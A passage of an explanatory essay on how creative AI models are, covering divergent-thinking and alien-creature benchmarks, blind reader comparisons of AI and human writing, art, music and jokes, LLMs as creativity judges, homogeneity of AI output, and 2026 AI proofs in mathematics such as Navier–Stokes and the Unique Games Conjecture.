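Zhuo and colleagues' results on the ordinary DAT also suggest that size is not enough. They tested 35 models with between 14 million and about 2.4 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank. For OpenAI's models, their fitted curve is

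score = 66.80 + 11.37x − 2.87x²

The numbers make sense if x is the base-10 logarithm of the model's size in billions of parameters. The curve then gives 66.8 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 78.1 for 100 billion and 75.1 for 1 trillion. The drop at 1 trillion is only weak evidence that the largest models are worse, because this type of curve has to turn down somewhere and the researchers had to guess the sizes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

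A model's maker affected its score about as much as its size did. At the same size, Mistral's models scored about 7 points higher than OpenAI's, which is more than one standard deviation of human scores. Zhuo and colleagues also had the models write plot summaries for 250 existing films and scored how widely the words in each summary ranged in meaning. Gains from size shrank on this task too, although the models may have remembered some of the plots.

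### Imagining an alien

Most of the models in these studies are more than a year old. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They adapted a task that the psychologist Thomas Ward published in 1994, in which people describe a creature from another planet. Ward found that most people's creatures had legs, matching left and right sides and other features of animals on Earth. Most creatures invented by professional science fiction writers did too.

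AlienBench gives a description one point for each of ten features that differs in kind from what is typical on Earth:

- symmetry
- sense organs
- movement
- body plan
- skin or covering
- reproduction
- source of energy
- communication
- habitat
- type of nervous system

A creature that rolls gets a point for movement, but one with six legs doesn't, because it still walks. A description gets no point for a feature it doesn't mention.

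Each of ten models wrote 30 descriptions for each of six prompts. Three LLMs scored the descriptions, with an agreement of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also paid 100 people online to respond to the basic prompt, "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." The table shows the results for people and seven of the models. The last column adjusts for length by giving results per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

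| | Basic prompt | All six prompts | Points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 6.88 | 6.55 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.56 | 5.42 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 | 5.14 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.20 | 4.72 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.18 | 4.97 | 0.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 4.36 | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.16 | 3.28 | 0.30 |
| People | 1.93 | not tested | not reported |

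Every model had a higher average score than the people, though GPT-6 Luna's lead of 0.23 points could easily be due to chance. Models with openly available weights averaged 5.40, compared with 4.58 for closed models. The top scorer was Ministral 3 14B, a small Mistral model from late 2025, and Mistral Large 4 came second on the basic prompt. These results fit the high DAT scores of Mistral's models in Zhuo and colleagues' study, and suggest that the way a company trains its models affects novelty at least as much as the models' general ability does.

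Length may explain much of the gap between models and people, because a long description has more chances to mention an unearthly feature and an omitted feature always scores zero. Ministral's descriptions averaged 1,916 tokens. The people were paid about £6 an hour and typically finished in 11 minutes, and Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen point out that such workers tend to write little and finish quickly. Of the people, 27% described an unearthly way of moving, but only 6% described an unearthly way of reproducing and 5% an unearthly nervous system. A short description of an animal is more likely to say how it moves than to cover its nervous system, so omissions probably explain some of those low figures.

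Length also affects the ranking of the models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on the total score but has the fewest points per 100 tokens of any model. Dividing by length is a crude correction that penalises long answers, because a score cannot exceed ten. It would be fairer to ask people and models for the same number of words, or to ask them about each of the ten features.

The results also depend on the prompt. The researchers reworded the basic prompt five times without changing its meaning, and the models' average scores differed by a median of 1.21 points between two wordings. When the researchers asked for a creature as different as possible from anything on Earth, every model averaged at least 8.68. The models could therefore depart from Earth's animals much more than they did when simply asked to imagine an alien. Nobody gave people that instruction, so we don't know how far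 people could have gone.

Some of the models' unearthly features may come from science fiction in their training data. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen print one of Ministral's creatures, a translucent flying animal with a glowing plasma core that lives in floating crystal caverns. It scored 6. Much of the creature's design would be familiar to many people who play video games, but the scoring compares creatures only with animals on Earth, not with other invented aliens.

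GPT-6 Astra's example, which scored 2.67, is the lanternback, a six-legged grazing animal that lives in a foggy belt of permanent twilight. Before it sleeps, it arranges loose stones in a ring around itself and taps each one into place, so that the stones carry the vibration of approaching footsteps to its feet. The habit is original and suits an animal that can't see far, but it earns no points because behaviour is not one of the ten scored features.

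## Stories, poems, pictures and music judged blind

Researchers also ask people to judge finished works, because a human reader can reward an idea that no marking scheme anticipated. The results depend heavily on who judges. In several experiments, general readers liked short AI-written texts at least as much as human ones. Trained writers preferred human work, except when a model had extra training on texts by the author it was imitating.

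### What researchers have to decide

In a blind comparison, the judges don't know who made each work. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), for example, hid which texts came from AI because earlier research found that people are biased against AI writing. Hiding the author removes that bias, but other design decisions can still change the result.

Trained writers notice faults that other readers miss, but they are a small share of readers. Results depend as much on the question as on the judges. Asking which text is better is a different test from asking which text a person wrote, because a model can pass as human by writing as badly as most people do.

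The results of blind comparisons depend partly on the human works chosen for comparison. A story posted online for fun is easier to beat than one an editor chose for a literary magazine. People may also help the AI model by editing its drafts or picking the best of many attempts. Köbis and Mossink found that readers couldn't tell AI poems from human ones when a person had picked the best AI poem, but could when the AI poem was chosen at random. The first result therefore reflects the person's selection as well as the model's writing.

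### Poems

In the best-known poetry experiment, from 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They used its poems without selecting the best ones. Non-expert readers then tried to tell which poems a person had written. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and rated the AI poems higher than the human ones on rhythm and beauty, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

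Porter and Machery suggested that non-experts may prefer AI poems because they are simpler and easier to understand. A clear imitation of T. S. Eliot can be more enjoyable on a first reading than Eliot's own poems, which often need several readings. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in a paper titled *ChatGPT's Poetry Is Incompetent and Banal*. Davis was not judging blind, but his objection is reasonable, because readers who know little poetry may not notice what an imitation lacks.

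The experiment is good evidence that even an early ChatGPT could write poems that ordinary readers enjoy, but weak evidence that it was as creative as the poets, who developed the styles it copied.

### Short stories and general readers

In August 2026, TIME reported on a study in which readers found AI stories more engaging than human ones. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University used three human stories from a respected literary journal or a published collection, and three matching stories by ChatGPT. According to TVN24's Polish news report *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi. Wyniki nowego badania*, more than 1,600 people each read one story and rated its quality and how much it drew them in. The researchers told each reader, truthfully or not, that a person or an AI model had written it.

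Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher than the human stories for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). The differences are small, but an editor had already selected the human authors, which makes them a harder baseline than most studies use.

In two further experiments, people read two unlabelled stories, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and said which was which. In the first, 39.93% of 424 people were right, and in the second, 51.97% of 481. The second result is consistent with guessing. Guessing would produce a score as low as the first less than once in 10,000 attempts, so something about the stories must have misled readers into taking ChatGPT's for the human one.

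Weisberg attributes the result to the AI stories being clearer and more direct. Their main message was usually explicit, while the human authors left readers to work it out from what the characters said and did. People may prefer predictable stories because subtle ones take more effort.

The study's main weakness is that it used only three stories on each side. With more than 1,600 readers, the ratings of those six stories are precise, but three other published stories might have done better or worse against ChatGPT. Readers rated quality and engagement, not originality, so the study does not show that ChatGPT's stories were more creative.

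Readers favoured AI writing in two informal tests. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence compared AI stories with stories by established fantasy authors, and 964 people voted. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the AI stories had the higher average rating and that one of them came first overall. The voters identified the origin of three stories correctly, got three wrong and were undecided on two. In a New York Times quiz with more than 86,000 readers, 54% preferred the AI passages. Both tests relied on volunteers, who may not be typical readers.

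Some people can recognise AI writing much better than this. In the Villanova study, readers who said they knew AI tools well did better at identifying the AI stories, while those who said they knew literature well did not. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%, and a study in which people who wrote with LLMs every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Weisberg mentions clues that a literary education doesn't teach readers to look for, such as frequent dashes and sentences of the form "not only X but also Y".

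### Trained writers and models trained on one author

The most informative fiction experiment used both kinds of judge and two kinds of AI writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate award-winning authors such as Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt. They had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt.

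GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions for 50 authors. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on selected examples. They bought each author's complete works, split them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe the events in each. For each author, they then trained a separate copy of the model to turn these descriptions back into the author's prose. They left out the original passages on which they had based the writing tasks.

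The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. For each pair, readers chose the better-written excerpt or, in a separate task, the one closer to the original author's style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios that divide the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one. Because readers had to choose one or the other, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. For the prompted models' writing quality, trained writers' odds ratio was 0.13. Its square root is 0.36, and odds of 0.36 to 1 mean that they chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. The ratio is easy to misread as a preference of almost eight to one for human work.

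The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI excerpt. The percentages for the prompted models come from this calculation, and those for the fine-tuned models are the paper's own estimates.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Better written, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |
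| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% |

Fine-tuning moved the trained writers from clearly preferring human work to preferring AI work, modestly on quality and strongly on style. Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author.

The experiment tested a narrow kind of creativity. The researchers supplied the events, so neither people nor models had to invent a plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues rightly reply that a literary writer still makes original choices of words, voice and framing, but those choices all served a style that somebody else had created. In Boden's terms, this was exploration rather than transformation.

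The models also competed against young writers imitating famous authors, not against the authors themselves. The fine-tuned models won, but they had trained on everything the author had published, while the writers had 20 samples and whatever they had read before. The comparison is a fair test of what a publisher could buy, but a less fair test of talent. Professional novelists writing in their own voice are harder to beat. When GPT-4 and the novelist Patricio Pron both wrote synopses for imaginary films, literary critics clearly preferred Pron's.

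### Why trained writers and general readers disagree

Trained writers in the Chakrabarty experiment disliked the features that made prompted AI text recognisable. Pangram, a commercial detection program, identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written. The more likely Pangram rated an excerpt to be AI-written, the less often trained writers chose it, but general readers did not penalise such excerpts. After the AI models were fine-tuned, Pangram flagged only 3% of their excerpts, and the trained writers' objections mostly disappeared.

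The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between the program's scores and the trained writers' choices. Clichés and two other measures of style together accounted for about a quarter, so most of what bothered the trained writers remains unidentified. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer had a measurable effect.

LLMs tend to produce probable wording, which can seem fresh to an occasional reader but clichéd to someone who reads fiction for a living and has met the same phrases many times. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) gives some support to this. Its mostly non-specialist raters gave slightly higher ratings to Reddit and AI stories with more predictable wording, though the correlations were weak, at most 0.23.

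General readers also disagree with each other much more than trained writers do. Agreement on the quality of the prompted excerpts (kappa) was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08, barely better than chance, among the general readers. The general readers' 57% therefore reflects a small average preference for the AI excerpts among people who mostly liked different things.

General readers' judgments are better evidence of whether AI fiction could sell, while trained writers' judgments are better evidence of whether AI can write something that experienced readers have not seen before. On the second question, the prompted models of 2024 did badly. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) describes another comparison of short stories, in which LLMs wrote fluent, complex prose but scored below people on novelty and surprise.

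### Pictures, music and jokes

Tests of other art forms have the same problems of selection and baseline. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander showed about 11,000 people 50 pictures, some by people and some by AI, and asked them which were which. The median participant identified 60% correctly. Six of the ten pictures that participants liked best were by AI. But Alexander chose the AI pictures by hand and avoided those that looked obviously artificial, so the test shows what an image model can do when a person with good taste picks from its output.

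Studies of AI music often test whether listeners can recognize it, not how good they think it is. In a 2025 survey for the streaming company Deezer, 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks, two of them entirely AI-generated. Deezer reported that 97% could not tell the difference, but this counted everyone who failed to identify all three tracks, including people who got two right. Guessing separately for each track would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so the listeners still did worse than chance. AI songs evidently sound human to most people, but the survey didn't measure whether listeners would rate them as highly as songs by good musicians.

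Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 and ordinary people write jokes to the same instructions, such as inventing a funny meaning for an acronym. Raters found the model's jokes funnier than those of 63% to 87% of the people, depending on the task. Few people are funny on demand, so this is an easy baseline. Gorenz and Schwarz therefore also compared ChatGPT's satirical headlines with real ones by professional writers at The Onion, and raters found the two about equally funny on average. This result is more impressive, although headlines are short and their format is easy to imitate.

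### Telling people that AI made the work

People usually rate the same work lower when they think AI made it. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports a study in which stories by the latest ChatGPT at the time were nearly as good as human ones, but readers marked down any story labeled as AI-written, even if a person had written it.

The largest study of the question had sixteen experiments and 27,491 participants. According to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, participants in the first five read poems and stories by ChatGPT and rated their quality, their creativity and how much they enjoyed them. The researchers then tried to reduce the penalty for labelling work as AI-written by changing the story's point of view, giving the AI human qualities and describing the work as a collaboration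 between a person and an AI model. None of these changes reliably reduced it. In the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, co-author Justin Berg calls the penalty "sticky" and says that readers who believe AI was involved find the work less authentic.

The penalty for an AI label can be small. In the Villanova study, the label "human" added about 3% to the ratings, less than the AI stories' lead in quality or engagement. The label may also affect people's ratings more than their behaviour. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labelled as human-written or AI-generated. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay just as much to finish it.

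*Know Your Author* (2026) did not find the penalty. Its roughly 250 readers, in three groups, gave stories an average of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, differences that could be due to chance. An experiment of that size would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and the difference between the human and AI labels was only about 0.14. It could easily have missed a small penalty like the one in the Villanova study, so its result does little to contradict the larger experiments.

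AI models, like people, favour text labelled as human-written. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) rewrote a text in different styles and asked which of two texts better captured a given style, sometimes swapping the human and AI labels. Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025) reports this preference in 556 people and a panel of LLMs. The models probably learned it from what people have written about AI.

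Researchers disagree about whether the penalty is an error. Il Foglio calls the idea that a life and hard work make a story worth more "an aesthetic prejudice". That description is fair if only the quality of the words matters, because the words are identical. But many readers also care whether what they are reading about really happened to someone. A poem about a dead child may move them partly because they believe the poet lost one, so they have a reason to respond differently if they learn that no one did. Haverals and Martin point out that literary scholars have long held that meaning depends partly on who readers think wrote a text and why.

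Blind tests are the right way to compare the quality of texts, and labelled comparisons understate how good AI texts are. But readers outside a laboratory often know or guess who wrote a text, so a novel that would win a blind test may still lose readers once they learn that AI wrote it.

### AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers have an LLM grade creative work. To test how well this works, Tutone and colleagues took 100 stories people had posted in response to writing prompts on Reddit and had five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, write 100 more. Then 115 people and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, rated the stories on 11 qualities from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. The table gives average ratings for four of the qualities.

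| | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Human raters saw little difference between the AI stories and those by Reddit users, who are a much easier baseline than published authors. The AI stories scored clearly higher only on elaboration and authenticity (how much a story seemed to have a genuine, personal voice). Llama rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so its creativity scores could not separate a good AI story from a bad one.

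Llama did only slightly better at ranking the human stories. Its ratings had a correlation with people's of 0.01 on surprise, 0.23 on creativity and, at best, 0.31 on elaboration, which is closely related to length and detail. Its ratings of creativity depended most on elaboration, whereas people's depended more on novelty, originality and surprise. Mathematical measures were no better. The Creativity Index, which checks how much of a text already appears word for word on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity.

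These results probably make AI judges look worse than they are. Each story got about 2.2 human ratings on average, and the average of so few ratings is too unstable for even a very good judge to match closely. Of the 115 people, 91% were native Italian speakers, and those who read the human stories in Italian read translations by Gemini 3 Pro. They were therefore partly judging AI's wording, which may have hidden some of the difference between human and AI writing. Tutone and colleagues also tested only one AI judge, a model from 2024, and note that other models, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4, may favour AI writing to different degrees.

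*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why models and people judge creativity differently. Earlier research had identified 26 standards that people use to judge creativity, including whether an idea is new, useful or enjoyable, but also whether it comes from a known brand, is fashionable or suits a mass market. Lyu and colleagues asked six LLMs how important each standard was. On average, the models rated 17 of the 26 as important. They ranked novelty first, as people do, but gave little weight to brands, fashion and markets.

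The researchers then checked whether this affected actual judgements. Three trained people and the six models rated 1,103 ideas from 293 people, such as ways to save water. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.50 with the human ratings. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast, which counted the most standards, agreed with people best (0.52 and 0.49). Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which counted the fewest, agreed least (both 0.41). The pattern is suggestive, but six models are too few to show that the number of standards caused it.

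A last experiment with 1,195 people used 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Including information about the product's context, such as its market or reputation, in some descriptions changed people's creativity ratings significantly but barely affected the models'.

The models aren't clearly at fault here. Most people would say that a famous brand doesn't make an invention more creative, so a judge that ignores the brand may be better at assessing the idea itself. But a researcher who wants to predict how people will react needs a judge that responds as people do. The models' indifference to brand is also hard to reconcile with Haverals and Martin's finding that a label naming the author influenced models. The two studies used different models and tasks, and models may treat authorship as relevant to style but a brand as irrelevant to novelty.

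The correlation of 0.50 is much higher than the 0.23 that Tutone and colleagues found for stories, partly because Tutone and colleagues used a type of correlation that gives lower numbers. If the ratings followed bell curves, their 0.23 would correspond to about 0.35 on the scale that Lyu and colleagues used. Lyu and colleagues also used trained human judges and short practical ideas, on which people probably agree more than on stories.

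Claims that AI is creative are therefore weaker when an AI model was the judge, especially if it compared AI writing with human writing. AlienBench also used LLMs for scoring, but it gave them a checklist of ten features, which leaves less room for a preference for AI prose.

### Many works together

In all the comparisons of stories and poems above, judges rated single works or pairs. Such ratings can't detect homogeneity, the similarity among many works. A reader may find one AI story original and change their mind after reading ten more with the same plot.

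Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked participants to write stories of about eight sentences and let some of them first get ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories with AI ideas were also more similar to each other than the ones people wrote alone.

Each writer therefore had a good reason to use the AI's ideas, although the stories as a group became less varied. This can happen even if every writer is honest and careful, because no writer sees what the model suggests to the others. It also complicates the usual definition of creativity, because an idea is novel only in comparison with other ideas. A suggestion that is new to one writer is no longer novel once the model has given it to a thousand writers.

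Models also repeat themselves and each other when they write alone. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, used the kind of open-ended questions that people really ask chatbots. In one example, the researchers asked each of 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. A judge who saw the river metaphor once might rate it well, because the repetition is visible only when many answers are compared.

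Part of this repetition comes from giving every model exactly the same short request. Real users often add details about what they want, which makes the answers differ more. Patel and colleagues note that better use of AI tools may produce more varied work, though they also cite evidence that changing the prompt can't remove the problem on its own. They looked at whether newer models repeat each other more than older ones, which concerns the trend rather than how similar the models are now.

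Fine-tuning might make AI writing more varied, because a model trained on Han Kang should write differently from one trained on Salman Rushdie. This is a guess, since Chakrabarty and colleagues did not measure how much their 30 models differed from each other. If so, the variety would come from the 30 human authors, and a publisher who wanted a new voice would still have to find a person who had one.

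## New results in mathematics and science

The sameness of AI writing fits a common argument that LLMs can only recombine what people already know, and tend towards the average, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote. Sergei Gukov, a mathematician at Caltech, makes the point about the average in Caltech's *AI program plays the long game to solve decades old math problems*. If you ask ChatGPT for a letter, he says, "it will come up with something typical".

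Joining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways is one of Boden's three kinds of creativity, so the objection that models recombine old material has force only if they find just the obvious combinations. The claim that models produce average work describes what a model writes when asked once. As with the word lists in the DAT, a user who can recognise the best of thousands of answers does not have to accept an average one.

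Anyone with the right tools can check whether a new idea in mathematics or a board game works, whereas people may never agree on whether a surprising line of poetry is good.

### Moves that people had not played

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo had trained on millions of positions from games between people and then improved by playing against itself. Move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo played, was one that strong players would almost never make. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's model of human play gave a person about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. AlphaGo played it because its search of possible continuations favoured that move.

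DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, is a stronger counterexample to the recombination argument because it had no human games to recombine. It started with only the rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and learned by playing against itself. In chess it often gave up pieces for long-term advantages, and grandmasters studied its games for new ideas.

Neither program was a language model, though, and board games have rules that fix every legal move and a final position that determines the winner.

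### Points on a plane

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than that would allow. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model and adds that mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

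According to OpenAI, the proof's key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, which studies how factorisation works in number systems beyond the whole numbers. That subject seems to have little to do with points on a plane, so the model had found an unfamiliar combination. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician whom OpenAI had asked to comment, wrote that no earlier AI proof came close to the standard of a top journal.

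In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed that the model had only found solutions that other people had already published. Bloom later signed the paper accompanying the 2026 result (Live in the Future, 2026). People who know the literature are still needed to check that a correct proof is also new.

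### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts flowing smoothly could reach infinite speed within a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would stop describing reality at such a "blowup". In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer, and its rules allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

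On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a blowup can happen. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force produces a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti. Its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company describes how it got there:

1. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can blow up.
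2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out friction, and found a blowup there.
3. Staff moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.
4. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.
5. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

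OpenAI representatives said that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, supplied the central idea. While most researchers in the area looked for blowups with computer simulations, they combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a single solution that blows up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the combined force was not smooth, so their construction did not meet the prize's conditions. The remaining step was to find a similar cascade of layers with a smooth force.

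Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already taken that step for the Euler equations in August, using several companies' models. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its effort after hearing of their progress and proposed publication arrangements that excluded Alpöge. He also asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, and says he got no answer. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". The company says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

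The dispute also affects how creative the result looks. People who hear a rumour that a problem has been solved have reason to believe a solution exists, so they run much less risk of wasting effort on it. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that even a rumour can now trigger "a massive amount of AI-powered effort". Bubeck said that the agents had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge, but Scientific American reports that the full Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included the Madrid papers. The result is therefore good evidence that AI agents can complete a line of research designed by people, but weak evidence that the agents can design one themselves.

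Buckmaster and Alpöge went further in November, when they released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a blowup with no outside force.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, as a doctoral student. It concerns puzzles such as choosing a colour for each guest at a party from a fixed set, where each rule links two guests so that one guest's colour determines the other's. For example, under one rule, if Anna wears red, Ben must wear blue, and if Anna wears green, Ben must wear red.

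The puzzle is easy when the guests can satisfy every rule. You can pick a colour for Anna, follow the rules from guest to guest, and try another colour if a rule fails. The conjecture says that the puzzle becomes extremely hard once the guests have to break even a few rules, because with enough colours, no efficient method can always tell a puzzle in which they can satisfy 99% of the rules from one in which they cannot satisfy even 1%. This assumes P ≠ NP, the standard belief that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find.

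The Unique Games Conjecture matters because it implies that one technique, semidefinite programming, gives the best efficient approximation for a wide range of problems. If the conjecture is true, nobody has to invent a new method for each of these problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018). Many experts doubted the conjecture.

OpenAI published a proof by an internal model on 6 October 2026, along with a version that Lean can check. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by "some crazy recursive construction".

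A code here is a way of writing a choice, such as a guest's colour, as a long string of symbols so that a checker can catch most cheating by reading only a few of them. Earlier researchers relied on two codes, called the long code and the short code. Moshkovitz wrote that the new one is "some alien craziness" rather than either of these.

Few people are better qualified to judge whether a construction in this field is new, but she was giving her first impressions on the evening of the release, and she found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. She suspects that a proof with a more natural code may exist. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently nobody yet understood this proof or almost any of the others in the release.

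A human team was working on a related problem at the same time. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), Dor Minzer of MIT heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof. Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker result, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that they too had built a new error-correcting code. Looking for a new code was therefore a natural step for experts, and the OpenAI model's achievement was finding one that proved the full conjecture.

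### What people contributed

The table sorts the cases by Boden's kinds of creativity. Selection means deciding which problems to attempt and which answers to keep.

| Case | Problem | Method | Selection | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | The rules of Go | Human games, then self-play | The program's search | Exploratory |
| Points on a plane | Erdős | The model, with ideas from number theory | OpenAI and outside mathematicians | Combinational |
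| Navier–Stokes | The Clay Institute | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, completed by AI agents | OpenAI staff and Lean | Exploratory |
| Unique Games | Khot | The model, with a new code | OpenAI staff and Lean | Exploratory, perhaps transformational |

The last classification is the most open to dispute. The proof is exploratory because it stays within an established strategy of encoding a choice and testing the code. It will count as transformational if the new code, once researchers understand it, changes how they think about such problems.

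Mathematicians who doubt AI's creativity mostly mean transformation. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford says that AI has not made "the kind of leaps of creativity that really involve creating new mathematics". Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University says that the Navier–Stokes agents followed in the footsteps of other mathematicians. Both spoke in September, before the Unique Games proof. Antieau's description still fits Navier–Stokes, but whether Abouzaid's claim still holds depends on how valuable the new code turns out to be.

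Two more results from the same autumn bear on the claim that models tend towards the average. The 3SUM hypothesis held that checking whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero takes time roughly proportional to the square of the list's length. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a simplified and strengthened version of a refutation that an internal Anthropic model had found. The refutation lowers the exponent only from 2 to 1.9992, but many researchers had treated the hypothesis as true, and a model that only repeated the prevailing opinion would not have refuted it. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture also went against expert opinion.

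In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, becomes unmanageable as the grid grows. Most experts had expected this result, so any originality is in the proofs.

### Why mathematics suits AI

A proof is much easier to check than to find, and Lean automates the checking. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove. Manuscripts without a Lean version are less certain to be correct. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, many but not all with Lean versions. Huxiu reports that the company withdrew three and corrected 14 the next day because of sign errors.

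Automatic checking makes it worthwhile to attempt a problem many times. If a model finds a proof in one attempt out of 1,000, then 3,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one proof, and the checker would identify it. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat itself. OpenAI's staff encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches to Navier–Stokes, which reduces this repetition.

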